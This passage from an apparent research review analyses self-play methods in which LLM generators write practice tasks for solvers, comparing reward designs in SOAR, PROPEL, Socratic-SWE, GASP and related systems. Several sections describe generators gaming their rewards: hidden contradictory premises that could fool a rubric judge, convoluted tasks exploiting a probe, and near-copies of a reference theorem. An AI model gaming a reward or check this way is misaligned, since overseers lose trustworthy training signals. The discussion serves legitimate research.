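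*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) also found that variety and validity are separate problems. In its R-Zero runs, most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds, despite R-Zero's KL and repetition penalties. Measures of wording barely changed, so they did not detect the loss. Two methods for slowing the generator's loss of entropy left the length and structure of its questions almost unchanged.

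Dineen and colleagues' method bans a random quarter of the generator's vocabulary in each batch, so it can't keep returning to the same phrases. This raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's from 38.3 to 36.5. A milder ban raised the smaller solver's average to 39.3. Questions became more varied with the ban, but the share with correct answers fell with or without it, from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

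### The cost of a quality judge

The Guide adds little computation compared with the eight proof attempts the solver already makes at every new theorem. Deciding what counts as quality takes more work. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rubric by running a long trial, reading the generated theorems, and adding a penalty for each flaw they found. Because the rubric explicitly penalizes chains of "or", their low share under the Guide shows that the rubric worked against a known flaw, but not that it would catch a new one.

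The average Guide score stayed high throughout training, but this doesn't rule out gaming, because the generator was learning to raise that score. It could, for example, write theorems with contradictory premises. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem can be hard if the contradiction is well hidden. The rubric covers redundant premises but not contradictory ones, so such a theorem could still score well if it had a clean conclusion and a relevant topic. Training on these theorems would teach the solver to look for contradictions instead of proving the targets. Bailey and colleagues don't report this happening.

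A fixed rule needs no judge, but it can also let bad theorems through. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), an earlier Lean system, accepted theorems that its solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of 32 attempts. It then removed the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to theorem length, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. It also favored theorems that resembled the unproved targets, to keep a mix of topics. The length rule always removes the same share, so if nearly every theorem becomes convoluted, most of them still get through. SGS overtook STP after about 1 million generated proofs, but the two systems also update their solvers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

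Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose measuring variety without asking a model to judge quality. They define a graph of theorems, connecting two if every solver of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving either one. They prove that, under several assumptions, including that the graph is well connected, a generator moving at random between neighbors lets the solver prove exponentially more theorems over time. But the new theorems could all be longer and longer arithmetic problems.

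They therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can already prove. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems. If one solver's six are all in one cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more new theorems within reach. A generator would choose neighboring theorems that spread out as far as possible. This method has no rubric to game, but it assumes the generator can find a theorem's neighbors efficiently, and the work is theoretical.

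Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a theorem useful changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on the solver's progress, for example by giving high scores to theorems that the solver practised on shortly before proving their targets. But a theorem could then get credit for a proof that the solver was about to find anyway.

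## SOAR and PROPEL: replacing the measured solve rate

A solve rate measures how hard a task is for the solver, but not whether practising on it helps. The most direct way to find out is to train a copy of the solver on the task and test what it has learned. SOAR, released in January 2026 by researchers at MIT, Meta and New York University, bases its generator's reward on the result of such a test.

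Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, designed SOAR to train a model on problems it almost never solves. They had a 3-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in three collections of competition math (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench) 128 times, and kept only the problems it never solved. This left 719, 1,428 and 316 problems, which they split into training and test halves. Training directly on such problems barely works, because a group of failed attempts gives almost no signal. The untrained model could still solve some of them, getting 7.5% of the MATH test problems right at least once in 32 new attempts.

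### A training run inside every training step

The generator and the solver start as copies of the same model. Each step of the outer loop, which trains the generator, works like this:

1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers. Its prompt lists some math topics but never shows it the hard problems.
2. The system divides the questions into four sets of 64.
3. In the inner loop, four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps, which makes 16 short training runs.
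4. Each trained copy answers the same 64 hard problems from the training half. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before the inner loop.
5. Every question in a set receives that set's reward, and the generator updates.

The system normally discards the trained copies. But when the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, one copy from the best set becomes the new starting solver, and the system saves that set's questions. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion. The threshold is low, since a gain of 0.01 on 64 problems is less than one extra solved problem.

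To test the questions, they trained fresh solvers on them together with the hard problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Plus questions from a generator rewarded by solve rate | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Plus questions from SOAR's trained generator | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus questions saved at SOAR's promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
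| Plus 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The saved sets held only 128 to 256 questions. They also raised the score on OlympiadBench, which SOAR never used for its reward, from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0%.

A SOAR run on a small model used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. To check whether extra computation alone would help, Sundaram and colleagues gave direct training four times as many attempts per problem, and it reached 12.4% on MATH. But training one fresh solver took only about 96 GPU-hours, and even four times that is far less than a SOAR run used. *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR for coding tasks and needed 109 GPU-hours for 20 outer steps. In that version, the 256 tasks in a step shared only two to four different reward values, so the generator got little information for the amount of compute used.

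### The comparison with a success gate

The solve-rate generator in the table used the 1 − p̂ reward with a success gate over 32 attempts. Its results were erratic, and questions from one of its three training runs helped solvers little or not at all. Its questions were also repetitive. A measure that estimates the number of distinct ideas in a sample of 128 questions gave 34.9 for the untrained generator, 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's generators, and 10.8 for the solve-rate generator.

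But this success gate was weaker than the ones in earlier systems. To match SOAR's procedure, Sundaram and colleagues averaged the scores over each set of 64 questions and gave every question the average. If 63 questions average 0.70 and the last is broken and scores 0, the broken one still receives 0.69. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding measured learning works better than rewarding set-averaged solve rates, but it doesn't test a gate that scores each question separately.

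SOAR's reward has the same weakness, because a broken question in a helpful set gets the same reward as the questions that made the set helpful.

### Do the answers need to be correct?

SOAR checks the format of each output but not whether the question makes sense or the answer is right. An output must contain a marked question and an answer that math software can read, and the system redraws any that don't. In one generated example, the task is to find x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and the given answer is 3, but the equation has two unknowns and doesn't determine x.

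Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge about 380 questions from each source, and concluded that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers.

| | Untrained generator | Solve-rate generator | SOAR generator | SOAR's saved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well posed | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Correct answer | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Estimated distinct ideas | 34.9 | 10.8 | 32.0–34.7 | 28.3 |
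| MATH score of solvers trained on them | | 14.1% | 19.1% | 18.9% |

The figures show that a set of questions with two thirds of the answers wrong can still help a stuck model, and can help more than a set with mostly correct answers. They don't isolate the effect of correctness, because the sets also differ in topic, difficulty and variety. Nobody trained on the same questions with both the original and the corrected answers.

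SOAR's saved questions and the solve-rate generator's questions were well posed about equally often, and the 1.1-point difference is well within sampling error. So well-posedness also can't explain why models learned more from the saved questions. Variety is the more likely reason, as Sundaram and colleagues suggest.

Wrong answers may do little harm here because the solver seldom reproduces them. The training was also short and included real problems with trusted answers. R-Zero trains its solver only on generated questions, so it has no such problems to help correct the solver's errors.

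This suggests that a data gate requiring a correct reference solution could be too strict when a model is stuck and needs varied practice. Such a gate would have removed about 67% of SOAR's saved questions. It is unknown whether training on the remaining third would have helped as much or more.

The case for gating the generator's reward on validity is different under SOAR. Wrong answer keys raise a difficulty reward, but SOAR rewards a generated set only if training on it improves accuracy on hard, real problems. SOAR still needs verified answers to those problems, but not to the generated ones.

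### PROPEL: predicting the solve rate

SOAR would be impractical for software tasks, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes. Even a solve rate is expensive there. Wolf and colleagues developed PROPEL, released in June 2026, to train a generator without running the solver during training. It has four stages:

1. The untrained generator writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times. A task counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one to three of eight attempts, or, for software, in some but not all of up to three.
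2. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and a small classifier called a probe learns to predict usefulness from the copy's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the generator. A program first checks each new task for validity. Invalid tasks receive −0.2, and valid ones receive the probe's score.
4. The real solver attempts fresh tasks from the trained generator, to test whether the predictions held up.

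The probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the generator can't raise its reward by changing its own activations and has to change the text of the task.

The probes were only modestly accurate, scoring between 59% and 66% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The real solver's results show that this was still enough to improve the generator.

| Tasks | Useful, before | Useful, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
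|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% | 66.5% | 90.9% |
| Coding puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% | 67.5% | 88.3% |
| Math, 3-billion-parameter solver | 24.7% | 41.9% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Math, 7-billion-parameter solver | 16.6% | 27.9% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Software bugs, repositories used in training | 21.8% | 26.6% | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Software bugs, new repositories | 9.8% | 19.6% | 83.6% | 75.1% |

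The math validity figures measure only whether questions follow the rules about the problem statement. The math usefulness figures include only questions on which two larger models, answering twice each, agreed all four times. So neither set of figures shows how many unsound questions the generator wrote.

Wolf and colleagues also trained a coding generator on the solver's real results. This took 53,664 solver attempts during training, and 14.0% of the generator's tasks were useful. PROPEL, which uses a probe to roughly predict those results, reached 20.0% with 22,592 attempts, all made before training. One likely reason PROPEL did better is that the measured label is all-or-nothing. If 10% of tasks are useful, about 65% of groups of four contain no useful task, but the probe still gives every valid task its own score.

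These experiments measured only the tasks PROPEL generated, and Wolf and colleagues do not report training a solver on them. They also kept the target solver fixed. If it improved, the labels from the first stage would go out of date.

### Most of the new bugs were too hard

For software, the probe's errors ran mostly in one direction. This table covers bugs with at least two completed solver attempts.

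| Bugs | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training repositories, before | 61.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Training repositories, after | 18.4% | 26.6% | 54.9% |
| New repositories, before | 72.1% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| New repositories, after | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

Far more of the bugs became too hard than moved into the useful range, although Wolf and colleagues describe the shift as a move into that range. The pool of labelled bugs may explain this. The solver had succeeded in 63% of attempts on that pool, so most of the useless bugs in it were too easy, and a probe could do fairly well just by recognizing easy ones. A generator trained on the probe's scores would then learn to avoid easy bugs but not ones that are too hard.

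The unsolved bugs may still be useful. Restoring the original code repairs each one, and two or three attempts are too few to show that the solver can't fix a bug. A success gate would have withheld the reward for all of them, but PROPEL doesn't have one.

The software gains are also uncertain because they come from a single run. On new repositories, the share of useful bugs rose from 6 of 61 to 29 of 148, a difference of about two standard errors. On the training repositories, the rise was only about one standard error.

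### Exploiting the probe

The generator learned to write tasks that the probe scored highly. For the smaller coding solver, the share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting and ordering, rose from 32% to 74%. One task that Wolf and colleagues present as a success is to sort a list, compute running totals and return the last one. The result is the sum of the list, whether or not it is sorted. The solver got it right in two of eight attempts, so the task is valid and suitably difficult, but it is needlessly convoluted, like the theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play.

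A stronger KL penalty reduced the concentration on one topic and the share of useful tasks. The math generator collapsed completely at β = 0.02, so Wolf and colleagues chose 0.1. The software run had no KL penalty.

They then collected valid tasks that the probe had scored as useful but whose real solve rate was outside the range, and trained a second probe with these as negative examples. In the next run, the generator received the lower of the two probes' scores.

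| Coding generator, 3-billion-parameter solver | Useful | Valid | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.1% | 66.5% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 74% |
| Lower of two ordinary probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 69% |
| Original probe and one retrained on its mistakes | 15.3% | 84.0% | 32% |

Retraining removed the concentration on one topic and kept about half of the gain in useful tasks. With a retrained probe alone, the generator switched to trivial text-editing puzzles, of which 99.7% were valid but only 1.8% were useful. These are single runs with one round of retraining, so it's unknown whether the generator would find new weaknesses in later rounds.

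PROPEL still needs the validity check it runs before the probe. When Wolf and colleagues dropped the check and rewarded the probe's prediction alone, the balance of usefulness and variety got worse. Even with the check, a valid task with a very low probe score can receive less than the −0.2 given to an invalid one, because the probe's score has no lower limit.

### Socratic-SWE: comparing directions of learning

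Socratic-SWE, also from June 2026, estimates what a task would teach without training a copy of the solver. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to plant software bugs and repair them. The method compares two gradients, which are directions in which training would move the model's weights. One, g, comes from the solver's attempts at the new task. The other, G, is the average over 100 trusted validation tasks. For a small training step of size η, the expected improvement on the validation tasks is approximately

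η · ‖g‖ · ‖G‖ · cos(g, G)

where ‖g‖ and ‖G‖ are the lengths of the gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Long patches tend to produce long gradients whether or not they are useful, so the reward keeps only the cosine:

R = V · cos(g, G)

V is a verifier gate with four checks. The task must be well formed, refer to code that exists, run consistently, and have tests that fail on the broken code and pass after at least one known repair.

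Xiao and colleagues compared this reward with three based on the solve rate. The untrained model scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Generator's reward | Score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 − p̂ | 47.4% |
| Highest at p̂ = 0.5, falling in a straight line | 48.2% |
| Highest at p̂ = 0.5, falling in a bell curve | 48.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 50.4% |
| Gradient alignment multiplied by a bell curve | 50.6% |

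The ranking is plausible but uncertain. The 1.6-point lead over the best difficulty reward is eight of the benchmark's 500 issues, and scores on the benchmark vary by about two points anyway. The 1 − p̂ reward also appears without a success gate, so a task that the solver never solved could earn the maximum. Removing the library of lessons that the system extracts from the solver's past attempts made a larger difference, lowering the score by 4.2 points.

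Computing and comparing the gradients took 1.3 of the 15 hours in each round. But the method uses solver attempts on every candidate task, which take the most compute and which PROPEL avoids.

The cosine reward still needs a validity gate, because a gradient can be computed even from a faulty test. But the gate gives an invalid task a reward of 0, while a valid task whose gradient points away from the validation tasks earns a negative reward. In a group containing both, the update would favor the invalid task.

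*CompassPlay* uses a similar cosine but also keeps the success gate, which requires a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. Averaged over three runs, it beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on math, although the math scores varied too much between runs for that gain to be reliable. In Lean, the generator was given the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient, and it learned to copy that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the rewarded theorems were near-copies. They were valid and their gradients matched the reference direction, so neither the gate nor the cosine could reject them. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

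*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards its generator for gradient alignment. The generator writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and the system checks their format but not their correctness. The questions still became better posed during training, which supports SOAR's premise that a reward tied to real problems can discourage some bad questions by itself.

### GASP: real problems as targets

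*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the solve rate and uses hard problems to guide the generator rather than to reward it. The hard problems are 146 real coding problems that several trained models had failed to solve in 100 attempts at every training checkpoint. The generator sees one of these and writes an easier variant, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds in 30% to 70% of attempts. The generator then writes a harder version of that variant without seeing the original, and the system accepts it if the solve rate is 10% to 50%.

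Both ranges exclude a solve rate of zero, so they act as success gates. Before these gates, a verifier gate rejects programs that are malformed, unsafe or inconsistent, and a novelty check rejects near-copies of earlier tasks. Without the novelty check, some runs lost variety. No check tests whether a variant leads towards the original problem. Jana and colleagues found that the generator often borrowed a problem's story instead of its underlying idea.

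GASP solved 33.7% of 216 newer problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero. Jana and colleagues chose GASP's checkpoints by their scores on those same problems, which inflates the result somewhat. Across three runs, GASP also solved 11 of the 146 target problems at some point, but often could no longer solve them at the next checkpoint. The other methods solved none of the targets because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem those methods solved. A new run of one of those methods might also have solved a few, just as SOAR's untrained model solved some of its "unsolved" problems on a second try.
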